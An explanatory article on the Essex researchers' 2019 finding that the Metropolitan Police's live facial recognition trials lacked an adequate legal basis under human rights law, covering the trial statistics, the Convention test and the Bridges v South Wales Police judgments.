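# Pete Fussey's argument that UK live facial recognition lacked an adequate legal basis

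## The London trials and the human rights test for police surveillance

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a list of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) tested it in ten deployments between 2016 and 2019. In July 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, two academics at the University of Essex, published a study of the last six, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. They concluded that no law explicitly authorised the technology, and that the authority the police inferred from their general powers was probably too vague to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would hold the trials unlawful if anyone challenged them.

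That is a hedged prediction about how judges would rule, but some of those who passed it on dropped the hedge. The civil liberties group Statewatch, in its notice of the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, wrote that the review had "found it to be unlawful", and the ACLU of Massachusetts (2019) wrote that the study had found a violation of the Convention. Computer Weekly kept closer to the text with "could be held unlawful". Many newspapers led with the error rate instead. The campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Sky News & others* (2019) lists headlines about 81% of suspects being innocent and a technology wrong "in four out of five cases".

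The authors were somewhat firmer on the narrower question of legal basis. In the University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019), Murray called the basis for the trials unclear and "unlikely to satisfy" the Convention's lawfulness requirement. But they drew no conclusion about police use of LFR beyond the trials, a question that courts have since considered in Wales and in London.

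### From camera to stop

Before each trial, the police drew up a watchlist of facial images for the software to compare with the faces of passers-by. They kept a separate "blue list" of officers and technical staff, who walked past the cameras so that evaluators could measure how often the system recognised them.

On the day, officers fixed cameras, usually two, to poles or a van and streamed the pictures to a nearby control room. The software located each face, turned it into a digital signature and scored its similarity to the signatures on the watchlist from zero to one. A score of 0.55 or above generated an alert. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and a lower one produces more matches but also more mistakes. According to the Met's documents, the system immediately discarded the signatures of people who matched nobody on the watchlist, and the police kept matching signatures for 30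 days.

An alert showed the street picture and the watchlist picture side by side. An officer judged, on the balance of probability, whether they showed the same person, a step that Fussey and Murray call adjudication. If the officer thought the match credible, the control room radioed a description to a team on the street, who tried to find the person, stop them and check who they were. Most people produced an identity document. Others gave a fingerprint on a mobile scanner, and anyone who refused risked being arrested and taken to the police station.

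The human step also has a legal purpose. Section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018 bars an organisation from taking a significant decision about someone by automated means alone unless the law requires or authorises it. In practice, the step was less orderly than planned. At the second Romford trial, officers on the street received alerts on handheld devices and frequently overruled control room colleagues who had decided to leave someone alone.

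### The researchers and their access

Fussey is a sociologist and criminologist who specialises in surveillance, and Murray is a human rights lawyer. According to the University of Essex's *Report on the police use of facial recognition technology identifies significant concerns*, Fussey went to the trials and the planning meetings, while Murray examined the Met's legal justification. Both belonged to the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project at Essex.

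The Met invited the researchers in but did not pay them, as Fussey and Murray (2023) explain in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of academic research, funded the study. *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, an ABC News story (Davies, 2019), made this less clear by saying that Scotland Yard had commissioned the study.

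The researchers had unusually good access. Fussey watched six deployments from beginning to end, mostly from the control room, and attended the briefings beforehand and the debriefings, which were usually held the next day. The researchers talked to officers of all kinds, and the Met never refused a request to speak to someone. They read the Met's legal and planning documents, interviewed the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch, and agreed a common set of statistics with the Met's evaluators. The Met saw a draft and chose not to use its right of reply, but it disputed the findings after publication.

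The research began only in June 2018, after the fourth deployment, so the authors could not examine in any detail how the Met had decided to run the trials or what legal advice it had considered at the time. They also did not cover data protection law, because neither is an expert in it. Their legal analysis relied mainly on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, because they expected any court challenge to do the same.

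### Forty-two alerts

The four deployments that the researchers missed were two Notting Hill Carnivals, a Remembrance Sunday ceremony and, some way from London, the docks at Hull. These are the six they saw:

| Trial | Date | People on watchlist | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 28 June 2018 | 489 | 5 |
| Stratford | 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 |
| Soho | 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 |
| Soho | 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 |
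| Romford | 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 |
| Romford | 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 |

There were 46 alerts in total, and Fussey and Murray analysed 42 of them. Of the other four, three came before the street teams were in place, so nobody could have acted on them, and one was a repeat alert for a person officers had already stopped that afternoon.

Officers judged 16 of the 42 alerts not credible. Some were easy to reject, such as two Soho alerts that paired people of different sexes. Officers tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases, but four times they lost them in the crowd. Of the 22 people whose identity they checked, 8 were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not. All five alerts counted at Stratford were wrong, though officers had judged every one credible. No officer rejected an alert until the third trial that Fussey observed.

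Correct matches were not always useful. At the first Romford trial, the software identified someone whose case the criminal justice system had already dealt with, because the watchlist was out of date. Officers took no action, but the match still counts among the eight correct matches. In Soho, a wrong match led to an arrest. The software mistook one person for another, and after officers stopped the misidentified person, a fingerprint check showed that they were wanted for something else.

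Eight out of 42 is 19%, and the newspapers' 81% is the remainder. Both are shares of alerts, not of faces scanned. If 10,000 people walk past a camera and the system generates ten alerts, eight of them wrong, the error rate is 80% of alerts and 0.08% of faces, and both figures are correct. The Met preferred the second measure, and Verdict reports that the force divided the number of wrong matches by the number of people scanned to get 0.1%.

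A commuter who wants to know the chance of a false alert on the way to the station needs the Met's figure. An officer looking at an alert, or a person the police have just stopped because of one, needs to know how often alerts are right. Fussey and Murray based their figure on alerts because comparing the people the system flags with the vast crowd it does not flag plays down what happens to those flagged, whose rights a stop most directly affects.

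Even so, the data do not fully support the description "81% innocent". Officers never established the identity of 20 of the 34 people: the 16 whose matches they had rejected and the four they lost. Fussey and Murray therefore used "verifiably correct" in their own totals instead of the usual terms "true positive" and "false positive". They allowed that it might be reasonable to assume the rejected matches were wrong, in which case at least 30 of the 42 alerts (71%) were errors. The only rate based entirely on completed checks is 64%, or 14 wrong out of 22. With numbers this small, a few different outcomes would have changed any of these percentages substantially.

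They are also old. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. By the Met's own measure, that is about three hundred times lower than the rate it quoted in 2019. Eight of the ten alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*; the Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. A later trial of fixed cameras in Croydon produced one false alert from 470,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. More accurate software weakens the complaint about wrongful stops, but it does not settle whether the police had legal authority to scan the crowd, which is subject to a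 separate test.

### The Convention test

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets it. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives the Convention rights effect in the United Kingdom. Under the Act, police forces and other public authorities act unlawfully if they breach one of these rights, and the person affected can bring a case in a British court.

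Article 8(1) gives everyone the right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. This right is qualified. Under Article 8(2), a public authority may interfere with it only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed purposes, such as public safety or the prevention of disorder or crime.

An interference is an act that engages the right, and it becomes a violation only if the authority cannot justify it. When police search a house under a proper warrant, they interfere with the occupants' right to respect for their home but usually do not violate it.

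A camera in a public street is a less obvious interference with privacy. The Strasbourg court held in *P.G. and J.H. v United Kingdom* (2001) that a guard who watches a street through closed-circuit television (CCTV) is in much the same position as any passer-by. Recording and processing the images can change that. In *Friedl v Austria*, the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to sift cases for the court, found no interference in police photographs of demonstrators. It gave special weight to the fact that the authorities had not entered the photographs in a data-processing system or used one to identify anybody. Police who use LFR process every face to establish identity. Fussey and Murray therefore treated the scan itself as an interference with the privacy of everyone who walks past, including the great majority who match nobody, and any retention of the footage as a further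 interference.

Once there is an interference, the police must justify it on three points: law, aim and necessity.

To be "in accordance with the law", an interference must have some basis in domestic law; the absence of a prohibition is not enough. That law must be accessible, so that people can find out what it is, and foreseeable, which means precise enough for a person, with legal advice if need be, to tell when it will apply and act accordingly. It must also protect against arbitrary use by limiting officials' discretion.

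For example, if police could search bags at railway stations under rules that existed only in an internal manual, those rules would not be accessible. If the police published them but the text merely allowed a search "where useful", travellers could not foresee when a search would happen. An officer could also search anyone he disliked without breaking the rules, which is what lawyers mean by arbitrary. A published rule that set out the grounds for a search, where officers may search and the rank of the person who must approve it would fix most of these problems. The rule need not all be in an Act of Parliament. In *Kennedy v United Kingdom* (2010), the Strasbourg court took account of a code of practice that the government had put online when it judged whether a surveillance statute was foreseeable.

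An interference with human rights that lacks an appropriate legal basis is unlawful, however well it works. Fussey and Murray write that necessity is considered only if there is such a basis.

The police rarely have difficulty showing a legitimate aim, because Article 8(2) lists the prevention of crime as one. Fussey and Murray had no significant concerns about this requirement.

Necessity is harder to establish. The interference must answer a "pressing social need" and be proportionate to its aim, and the authorities must give relevant and sufficient reasons for it. Fussey and Murray read this as two steps and warn against merging them into a general weighing of harms and benefits. They give the example of photographs that police take of people in custody. The first step is to decide whether to interfere at all, and it may be necessary to keep pictures of people who were convicted but not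 of people who were questioned and released. The second step, proportionality, covers how long the police keep the pictures and who may look at them. English judges phrase the test differently, asking among other things whether the objective is important enough to limit a right and whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, but Fussey and Murray regard the two versions as equivalent in effect.

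Articles 10 and 11 protect freedom of expression and freedom of assembly and association. The police may restrict these freedoms only if the restriction has a legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Live facial recognition may affect both freedoms because people who expect the police to identify them may stay away from a meeting or protest they have a right to attend. Researchers dispute the size of this "chilling effect", though Fussey and Murray cite several studies that point to its existence.

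## What Fussey and Murray argued about the London trials

The police have to justify scanning faces in a public street only if a scan is an interference. No court had ruled on that by July 2019, so Fussey and Murray worked out an answer from cases about other techniques.

They started from the fact that LFR, unlike the guard in *P.G. and J.H.* who only watches the street, measures each face and turns the result into data that can identify the person. In *Reklos and Davourlis v Greece* (2009) the Strasbourg court called a person's image "one of the chief attributes of his or her personality". It had also treated recording someone's voice for later analysis as an interference, even where the police questioning itself was not one. The closest comparison was *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), a case about fingerprints, DNA and cell samples in police files. A facial signature, like a fingerprint,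 is a measurement of the body that can identify one person. The purpose of LFR is to identify people by processing their pictures, which the authorities in *Friedl* had not done.

The conclusion matters because the Met discarded the signatures of people who matched nobody. If only keeping data interfered with Article 8 rights, most of the crowd would have had little ground for complaint. The cases do not quite prove that a momentary comparison also interferes with those rights, though the inference is reasonable. *S and Marper* concerned material that the police kept, and *Friedl* explains why some photographs fell outside Article 8 without establishing that everything else falls inside it. The court also held in *S and Marper* that a state claiming "a pioneer role" in new technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance, which left British police little room to use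 the technology's novelty as an excuse.

### The six sources in the legal mandate

No Act of Parliament explicitly authorises the police to use LFR. Fussey and Murray cited the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which does this for several other surveillance techniques, as an example of an explicit legal basis. The Met relied instead on a "legal mandate" document dated 23 July 2018, which cited five sources of law. A companion document of January 2019 added a sixth, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA).

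| Source | What it does | Could it authorise LFR? |
|---|---|---|
| Common law | Gives the police general powers to keep order and deal with crime | Possibly, by implication |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Requires a legal basis for any interference | No |
| Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Lets the public ask for information about police activity | No |
| RIPA | Regulates covert surveillance | No |
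| Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 | Applies a code of practice to surveillance cameras | Possibly, by implication |
| Data Protection Act 2018 | Sets conditions for processing personal data | No |

A law can regulate a technique without authorising it. The Data Protection Act, for example, sets conditions for a force that processes biometric data, and the Human Rights Act requires a legal basis but does not provide one. The Met accepted that RIPA did not directly apply to openly deployed cameras but thought it should guide their use.

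The common law was the more promising source. According to the mandate, the police may do anything that is not contrary to law in order to protect life and property, preserve order, prevent offences and bring offenders to justice. LFR can plausibly help with all of these, so the Met could argue that the power to use it is implied. The argument from the Protection of Freedoms Act is weaker. Section 33 covers how the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice applies, and although the Code discusses facial recognition, the section mainly regulates CCTV. Tony Porter, then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told the researchers that his code carried no powers of sanction.

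Hannah Couchman of Liberty objected to the whole method, comparing it to drawing a Venn diagram of existing laws and claiming to find permission where they overlap.

### Why the implied powers looked too vague

In *P.G. and J.H.*, the Strasbourg court accepted that implied powers are a sufficient legal basis for officers to note evidence and store exhibits. But it said that more invasive measures, such as searching private property or taking body samples, need "specific statutory or other express legal authority". Fussey and Murray considered LFR closer to these invasive measures than to noting evidence or storing exhibits.

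Fussey and Murray were concerned about the quality of law. A passer-by cannot tell from the common law duties whose face the police may look for, where they may look or how serious the offence must be. In *S and Marper* the court had already said that a purpose such as preventing or detecting crime is "worded in rather general terms" and open to extensive interpretation.

Fussey and Murray could draw on two rulings about common law police powers in *Catt*. Police had openly watched John Catt at protests and kept information about him on a database of "domestic extremism". In the UK Supreme Court in 2015, Lord Sumption wrote that the common law lets the police obtain and store information for policing purposes, but that these powers "do not authorise intrusive methods of obtaining information". In January 2019, the European Court of Human Rights found "significant ambiguity" in the criteria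 for collecting the data and was concerned that the collection lacked a clearer legal basis.

This is good support, but it isn't decisive. Lord Sumption's sentence supports the argument only if LFR is an intrusive method, which the *Bridges* judges later had to consider. In the Strasbourg passages, the court expresses concern about the database but does not hold that it lacked a lawful basis.

Another difficulty is that *P.G. and J.H.* concerned covert surveillance. People who do not know that the police are listening cannot object or take precautions, which is a strong reason to require detailed rules in advance. The Met, by contrast, gave several days' notice of most of the trials that Fussey watched, handed out leaflets and, with one exception, put its signs where people could read them before they came into camera range.

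Fussey and Murray again relied on *Catt* for their answer. In that case, the Strasbourg court said its covert surveillance cases should guide it even though the police had watched Catt openly, because the state's powers were obscure and the technology was becoming more sophisticated. The court said this when discussing necessity, so it supports the argument about legal basis only indirectly. The Met's decision to take guidance from RIPA is better support, since it suggests that the force itself saw LFR as more than ordinary CCTV.

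The cameras were also harder to avoid than the signs implied. At some sites a pedestrian could cross the street, but at one the detour took an extra 18 minutes, and officers sometimes treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious. The signs gave the time and place of a deployment but were less clear about whom the police were looking for. A visible camera weakens the comparison with a hidden microphone, but it does little to help people foresee who will be on a watchlist when they cannot find out who qualifies for it.

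### A new law or better published rules

If the implied powers are too vague, bodies other than Parliament may be able to fix the problem. *P.G. and J.H.* refers to "statutory or other" authority, and *Kennedy* allowed a code published online to count towards foreseeability. Fussey and Murray inferred that public guidance is likely to be especially important where there is no explicit legal basis, which implies that good guidance might have made the trials' legal basis adequate. But the code in *Kennedy* supplemented a statute, RIPA, so the case does not show that a policy can do the same for powers based only on the common law.

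Fussey and Murray give two versions of their conclusion. In the first, the problem is the Met's implicit authority "coupled with" the lack of clear guidance online, and the force might solve it by publishing precise rules. In the second, it is "highly possible" that a court would find police use of LFR unlawful without explicit legal authorisation in domestic law, which a force cannot easily address by rewriting its own policy. The legal authorities they cite support the first version better than the second.

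The second version also fits poorly with their disclaimer that they draw no conclusions about police LFR in general, because it refers to "police deployment of LFR technology" without mentioning London or trials. Some overlap was hard to avoid. Neither the common law nor the 2012 Act distinguishes a trial from an ordinary operation, so if they cannot authorise a trial, they probably cannot authorise an ordinary operation either. Fussey and Murray also deliberately took a wider view in their legal sections, partly because members of the trial team had discussed adding LFR to the cameras on public transport. Their criticism of the guidance is easier to confine to the trials, since it concerns what the Met had published by then.

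### A mandate after five trials

The Met had completed five of its ten trials by the date on the mandate, the first of them almost two years earlier. Fussey and Murray could not tell whether an earlier version existed. They argued that if the force had not identified a legal basis before it began, it could not have ensured that those trials were lawful, and a court might find them arbitrary for that reason.

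Outside pressure may explain the timing. MayorWatch's *Met urged to set out legal basis for facial recognition technology* reports that the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body, found the legal basis unclear and asked the Met to publish its view before any more trials. The Greater London Authority's *Independent panel delivers report on police's use* includes a statement on behalf of those running the trials, which acknowledged that there was "currently no specific legal framework" and promised to carry out the panel's remaining recommendations by the end of July. The sixth trial took place on 26 July, three days after the date on the mandate.

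The delay is the weakest of the points about legal basis, because if the common law authorised LFR in 2016, it did so whether or not the Met had put that in writing. The delay is better evidence on foreseeability. The Met's website for the trials seems to date from 15 July 2018, so during the first five trials the public had no detailed account of how the force meant to use the system. Earlier documents did exist. Humberside Police, which worked with the Met on the trial at Hull docks, referred to a Met privacy assessment of April 2016, but the researchers never saw it. The Met also refused a freedom of information request for its assessment of the 2017 Remembrance Sunday trial, because it was still reviewing the document and intended to publish it later.

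### The case on necessity

Fussey and Murray also questioned whether the trials were necessary in a democratic society, which a better legal basis would not have settled. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would say the trials were not necessary. They had seen no police document that properly set out why scanning these crowds was justified.

The mandate's passage on necessity argues largely that the trials were needed to evaluate LFR. That is a reason to do research, which could have been done in other ways. In Berlin, the authorities had tested facial recognition with a watchlist of volunteers. American government evaluators had tested it in live conditions without sending police after the people it matched. Fussey and Murray found no sign that the Met had weighed these options before it began. The force did run a trial with a volunteer watchlist in April 2019, but only after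 it had finished all ten public deployments. Its evaluators said the results offered only limited lessons for real operations, and they may well have been right.

The Met was correct that LFR in a public place is not "intrusive" under RIPA's technical definition. But Fussey and Murray argued that the force went on to treat LFR as benign, and that its documents did not seriously examine how a system that processes every face differs from a camera that somebody merely watches.

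As a result, the Met's proportionality analysis did not adequately consider most of the people affected, including passers-by who were not on any list and people whom the software wrongly matched. Greater Manchester Police had faced a similar question about LFR in a shopping centre and ended its involvement in 2018. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner explained that the group the police hoped to find was tiny compared with the number of people whose faces the system would process.

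Met officers argued to the researchers that the usual ways of finding wanted people are often highly intrusive too. This is a fair point, and if true it belongs in a necessity analysis, because LFR might then intrude less on the person the police want. In its data protection assessment, the Met asserted that LFR was "less intrusive" for finding such people, but it did not weigh that benefit against LFR's effect on everyone else who walked past.

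This evidence is mostly about paperwork. Poor documentation makes the trials harder to defend, because the authorities must give relevant and sufficient reasons for interfering with rights. It does not prove that a deployment was unnecessary, and the Met could have given a court reasons and evidence that it had never written down for the researchers.

### Who counted as "wanted"

All six trials that Fussey observed used a watchlist of people "wanted by the police and the courts", a phrase that covers people in very different positions.

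When a man charged with robbery skips bail and a court issues a warrant for his arrest, a judge or magistrate has looked at the case, and he is avoiding the proceedings. Under Humberside Police's 2018 policy, however, the force could circulate someone as "wanted by police" without involving a court. If a witness named a woman to an officer as the person responsible for a theft, officers should record her as a suspect. The force could then circulate her as wanted if an inspector reviewed the case and decided that she should be arrested. She may not know that anyone suspects her, and officers might find her by knocking on her door.

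It is much easier to argue that the police need LFR to find the man. Fussey and Murray compared this distinction to the one in their custody photograph example. They argued that each category on a watchlist probably needed its own necessity analysis, and a new one whenever the criteria changed. The Met's documents contained a single analysis for all the categories.

Nobody outside the Met could be sure that it defined "wanted" as Humberside did, and a 2016 freedom of information request on the subject appeared to have gone unanswered. The July 2018 data protection assessment also left out how serious the offence had to be. The Met refined its threshold from December 2018, but Fussey and Murray still found considerable ambiguity. This vagueness made the watchlist hard to justify as necessary and hard for the public to foresee.

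The Met's assessments listed other possible targets, including people at risk of harm and people who might harm themselves or others. In February 2019 the force added that it was not then testing these categories. But Big Brother Watch had reported that the watchlist for Remembrance Sunday in 2017 contained "fixated individuals" who were not wanted for any crime, and the Met did not deny this when asked.

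Fussey and Murray cautiously suggested that watchlists might be subject to a threshold based on the seriousness of the crime, similar to the limit the Court of Justice of the European Union set in *Watson* (2016). The court held that only the fight against serious crime could justify access to retained communications data. Such a threshold might matter because, in the trials, the software sometimes flagged a person for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, and officers arrested them for a lesser one that would probably not have put them on the list.

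### The Met's reply and the 2018 claim

The Met did not use its right of reply to the draft and responded only after publication. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, quoted Deputy Assistant Commissioner Duncan Ball, who was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone". Ball said that the force's approach had developed during the pilot, that the deployments had found wanted offenders and that the public would expect the police to try new methods. In these remarks, he defended the usefulness of LFR but did not explain which law authorised it or why the common law was precise enough.

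A court might have obliged the Met to explain, because a legal challenge was already under way. On 24 July 2018, the day after the date on the mandate, Big Brother Watch and the Green Party peer Jenny Jones issued a High Court claim against the Metropolitan Police Commissioner and the Home Secretary. They asked for permission to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. They relied on Articles 8, 10 and 11, according to *Big Brother Watch and Baroness Jenny Jones begin landmark legal challenge* (2018), published by their solicitors, Leigh Day. They also argued that the police lacked a legal basis for the technology, according to the firm's *Legal challenge launched over "dangerously authoritarian" facial recognition cameras*.

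The claim was still pending when the Essex study appeared a year later. Big Brother Watch cited the findings in calling on the Met to stop, and said that if the force used LFR again, "we'll see them in Court". The group was still pursuing the case in September 2019, after the High Court had rejected the separate challenge to South Wales Police, according to Big Brother Watch's *New Statesman* (2019). On 27 January 2020, Jones declared the proceedings as an interest in the House of Lords, and the minister declined to discuss the case because it was, in her word, "ongoing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2020).

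The public record of the claim seems to end there, with no known judgment and no clear account of the outcome. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, counts a later case against the Met, brought by Shaun Thompson and Big Brother Watch's director Silkie Carlo, as the second major court challenge to police LFR in England and Wales, after *Bridges*. The earlier claim therefore probably never produced a ruling. Thompson and Carlo's case concerned only the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), so as far as the public record shows, no court has decided whether the London trials were lawful.

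## Bridges v South Wales Police, 2019 and 2020

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court over LFR with Liberty's support. The lawyers in the case told the judges that no court anywhere had considered the technology before. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019), sitting as a Divisional Court of the High Court, dismissed his claim on every ground on 4 September 2019. Bridges appealed, and on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for him on three of five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

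The Essex report came out between the first hearing, in May 2019, and the first judgment. Neither court mentions it in its reasoning. The Divisional Court did cite Cardiff University's evaluation of the Welsh pilot, and the Court of Appeal dealt with two requests to rely on newer documents, neither of which was the Essex report. Where the judges agree with Fussey and Murray, they seem to have reached the same conclusions independently.

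### Two days in Cardiff

South Wales Police led the national trials of LFR, with money from the Home Secretary. The force called its pilot AFR Locate and used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, at events including rugby internationals, pop concerts and an Elvis Presley festival. The system may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

On 21 December 2017 officers parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, and ran the system from 8am to 4pm. Their three watchlists contained 919 people: one suspected of a serious crime, 382 wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. Bridges said he came within about ten feet of the van and had no warning before he was close to it.

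On 27 March 2018 the force pointed its cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition at the Motorpoint Arena, while Bridges was at a protest outside. People involved in earlier protests there had caused criminal damage and made two hoax bomb calls. The watchlists covered people arrested at the previous year's event, 347 people wanted on warrants, and 161 suspects, whose alleged offences ranged from minor to very serious. The software correctly identified a woman with a suspended sentence for a false bomb report. Officers told the event commander but took no further action.

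The force had deleted its footage after 31 days, so it could not check whether the cameras had filmed Bridges. It accepted that they had, because both sides wanted guidance on the law before the technology spread. Bridges dropped his claim under Articles 10 and 11, so neither court decided whether facial recognition outside an arms fair deters people from protesting.

### What the Divisional Court decided

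Fussey and Murray had inferred from older cases that a scan is an interference even if the police discard the result at once. South Wales Police argued that it was not, because people expect cameras in public places, the scan is almost instantaneous, and no officer ever sees the biometric data of someone who matches nobody. Haddon-Cave and Swift disagreed. They compared the measurements of a face to a fingerprint, which is also on public view, and held that Article 8 applies if the police capture, store and process biometric data "even momentarily", which gave the Essex argument the direct authority it had lacked.

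Bridges then lost on two questions of law: whether the police had any power to use LFR, and whether the rules governing that power were adequate.

On whether the police had the power to use LFR, the judges began with a constable's common law duty to prevent and detect crime, which carries a power to take steps to do so. Earlier courts had held that this power covers photographing people in the street and keeping the pictures. The only obstacle was Lord Sumption's statement in *Catt* that common law powers do not include "intrusive methods" of obtaining information. He gave entry onto private property and assault as examples, and the judges concluded that he meant physical intrusion. Police need a warrant to search a house because entering without permission is a trespass, and a statute to take fingerprints because using force on someone's hand is an assault. A camera involves neither, and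 the judges found LFR "no more intrusive than the use of CCTV in the streets", so the police did not need a new statutory power. The legal basis for the watchlists was clearer still, because the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 explicitly lets the police take, keep and use photographs of people they have arrested.

Fussey and Murray had relied on the same sentence to argue that a technique as invasive as LFR needs clearer authority. Lord Sumption's examples support the judges' reading. However, according to the Court of Appeal's later summary of another passage in *Catt*, the police there had not used an intrusive technique "such as bugging or DNA sampling". A microphone can record a conversation without anybody touching the speaker, so he may have had more than physical intrusion in mind. This is not enough to sustain Fussey and Murray's reading, because the appeal judges accepted that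 the absence of such techniques was "a feature of the present case too".

When it assessed the quality of the rules, the Divisional Court found three sets in addition to the common law: the Data Protection Act 2018, the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice and the force's own policies. The Act, for example, allows the police to process biometric data without consent only where this is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement. Bridges wanted the law to limit watchlists to serious criminals at large, and cameras to places such as airports and big public events. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, wanted the law to specify which categories of people could be on watchlists, and wanted an independent body to approve their inclusion. The judges thought it "neither necessary nor practical" for legislation to go into such detail.

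This resembles the Venn diagram of existing laws that Hannah Couchman of Liberty had objected to, except that the judges had already found the power to use LFR in the common law and looked to the other sources only for limits on it.

The judges also gave little weight to the Strasbourg judgment in *Catt*, because it had left the question of legal basis undecided and the Supreme Court's earlier ruling in the same dispute was binding on them. Fussey and Murray had expected a British court to follow the Strasbourg cases, and underestimated how far domestic precedent would control the result.

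The judges closely scrutinised proportionality and still found for the police. The force had publicised its deployments, had used the cameras for a limited time, in a limited area and for a specific purpose, and had not wrongly arrested anyone. The software would have deleted Bridges's data almost at once, and no officer had tried to find out who he was. With ordinary CCTV, the police could not have known whether anyone on a watchlist was there. Over the whole pilot, LFR had led to arrests or other disposals in 37 cases where existing methods had failed to find the person.

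Bridges argued that the police should not have used LFR to look for people suspected of minor crimes. The judges called this misconceived because the software would have scanned him in the same way whoever was on the list, and a longer list benefited the public more. Their reasoning weakens the case for the seriousness threshold that Fussey and Murray had suggested, but it is strongest when applied to a passer-by who triggers no alert. A longer list affects the people added to it and gives the software more faces that it could wrongly match to passers-by.

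### Fussey and Murray's reply

Fussey and Murray responded in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, a chapter in a collection from the AI Now Institute, an American research group. They wrote it between the appeal hearing in June 2020 and the judgment. They still thought the common law "inappropriately vague", and they called the finding that LFR is not intrusive "clearly contentious". That finding also seemed to them inconsistent with the judges' own conclusion that LFR engages the privacy rights of everyone who passes the camera.

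The inconsistency is smaller than they suggest, because a police method can interfere with Article 8 rights and still fall within common law powers, as the Supreme Court had held about the information on John Catt. Their criticism works better against the comparison with CCTV. In deciding whether Article 8 applied, Haddon-Cave and Swift wrote that AFR Locate "goes much further than the simple taking of a photograph". Twenty-one paragraphs later, in considering police powers, the judges wrote that it "simply involves taking a photograph" and using algorithms to look for a match.

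Fussey and Murray were also sceptical about the regulators. By law, the Biometrics Commissioner dealt only with fingerprints and DNA. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner was mainly concerned with CCTV, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner with covert operations. As for the Information Commissioner, they argued that data protection law does not fully address whether LFR is necessary or proportionate. That is doubtful, given the "strictly necessary" test in the Data Protection Act, and the Court of Appeal held that the Act allows a proper examination of proportionality.

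Fussey and Murray described the Divisional Court's finding on the common law as "a key point of contention" in the appeal. This was wrong about the power to use LFR. The appeal judges recorded that it was "now common ground" that South Wales Police had that power, and they did not consider the point. The parties still disagreed about whether the rules on using LFR were precise enough. Fussey and Murray added that, whatever the outcome, an explicit legal basis would give the police and the public much-needed clarity. This argument for passing a law does not depend on whether the existing legal basis is adequate.

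### The "who" and "where" defects

The three appeal judges were unanimous:

| Bridges's ground of appeal | Result |
|---|---|
| The interference was not in accordance with the law | Succeeded |
| The interference was disproportionate | Failed |
| The force's data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Succeeded |
| The Divisional Court should have ruled on the force's policy document for sensitive data | Failed |
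| The force breached its equality duty | Succeeded |

The Divisional Court had taken into account that the pilot was unfinished and that the force might improve its policies. The appeal judges found the lower court's references to future reconsideration "a little curious". They wrote that an interference either is in accordance with the law or is not, and that a trial has to meet the same requirement as any other operation.

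The judges also rejected the comparison with CCTV. Both sides accepted that a more intrusive measure needs a more precise law, and the judges placed LFR somewhere between the police notes in *Catt* and the stored fingerprints and DNA in *S and Marper*. They gave four reasons: the technology was new, it processed the faces of many people of no interest to the police, the law classed the data as sensitive, and the processing was automated. They did not consider *S and Marper* a close analogy, because it concerned the indefinite retention of material from people who had not been convicted.

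The force's documents failed on two points, the first of which was who could go on a watchlist. The privacy impact assessment listed people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges regarded the first three categories as objective, but the last could cover anyone who interested the police. A later assessment omitted that category, but this did not fix the problem. Under the force's operating procedure, watchlists should be proportionate and necessary, and officers should consider the size of the list and the quality of the images, but the procedure did not specify who could be included.

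The second point was where the police could put the cameras. When the judges asked the force's barrister for a rule on this, he could not show them one. The nearest thing was a statement that the force had used LFR at "all event types", from large music and sporting events to indoor arenas, which did not limit where officers could use it next. According to the Divisional Court, the force generally chose places where it could scan the most faces. The appeal judges said a real limit could be, for example, a requirement that police have reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist will be there. A good rule on who can be put on a watchlist might therefore also settle where the cameras can go.

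The software almost immediately deleted the data of anyone it did not match, and the judges considered this safeguard crucial. They hoped the force would change its rules to require deletion instead of merely describing it.

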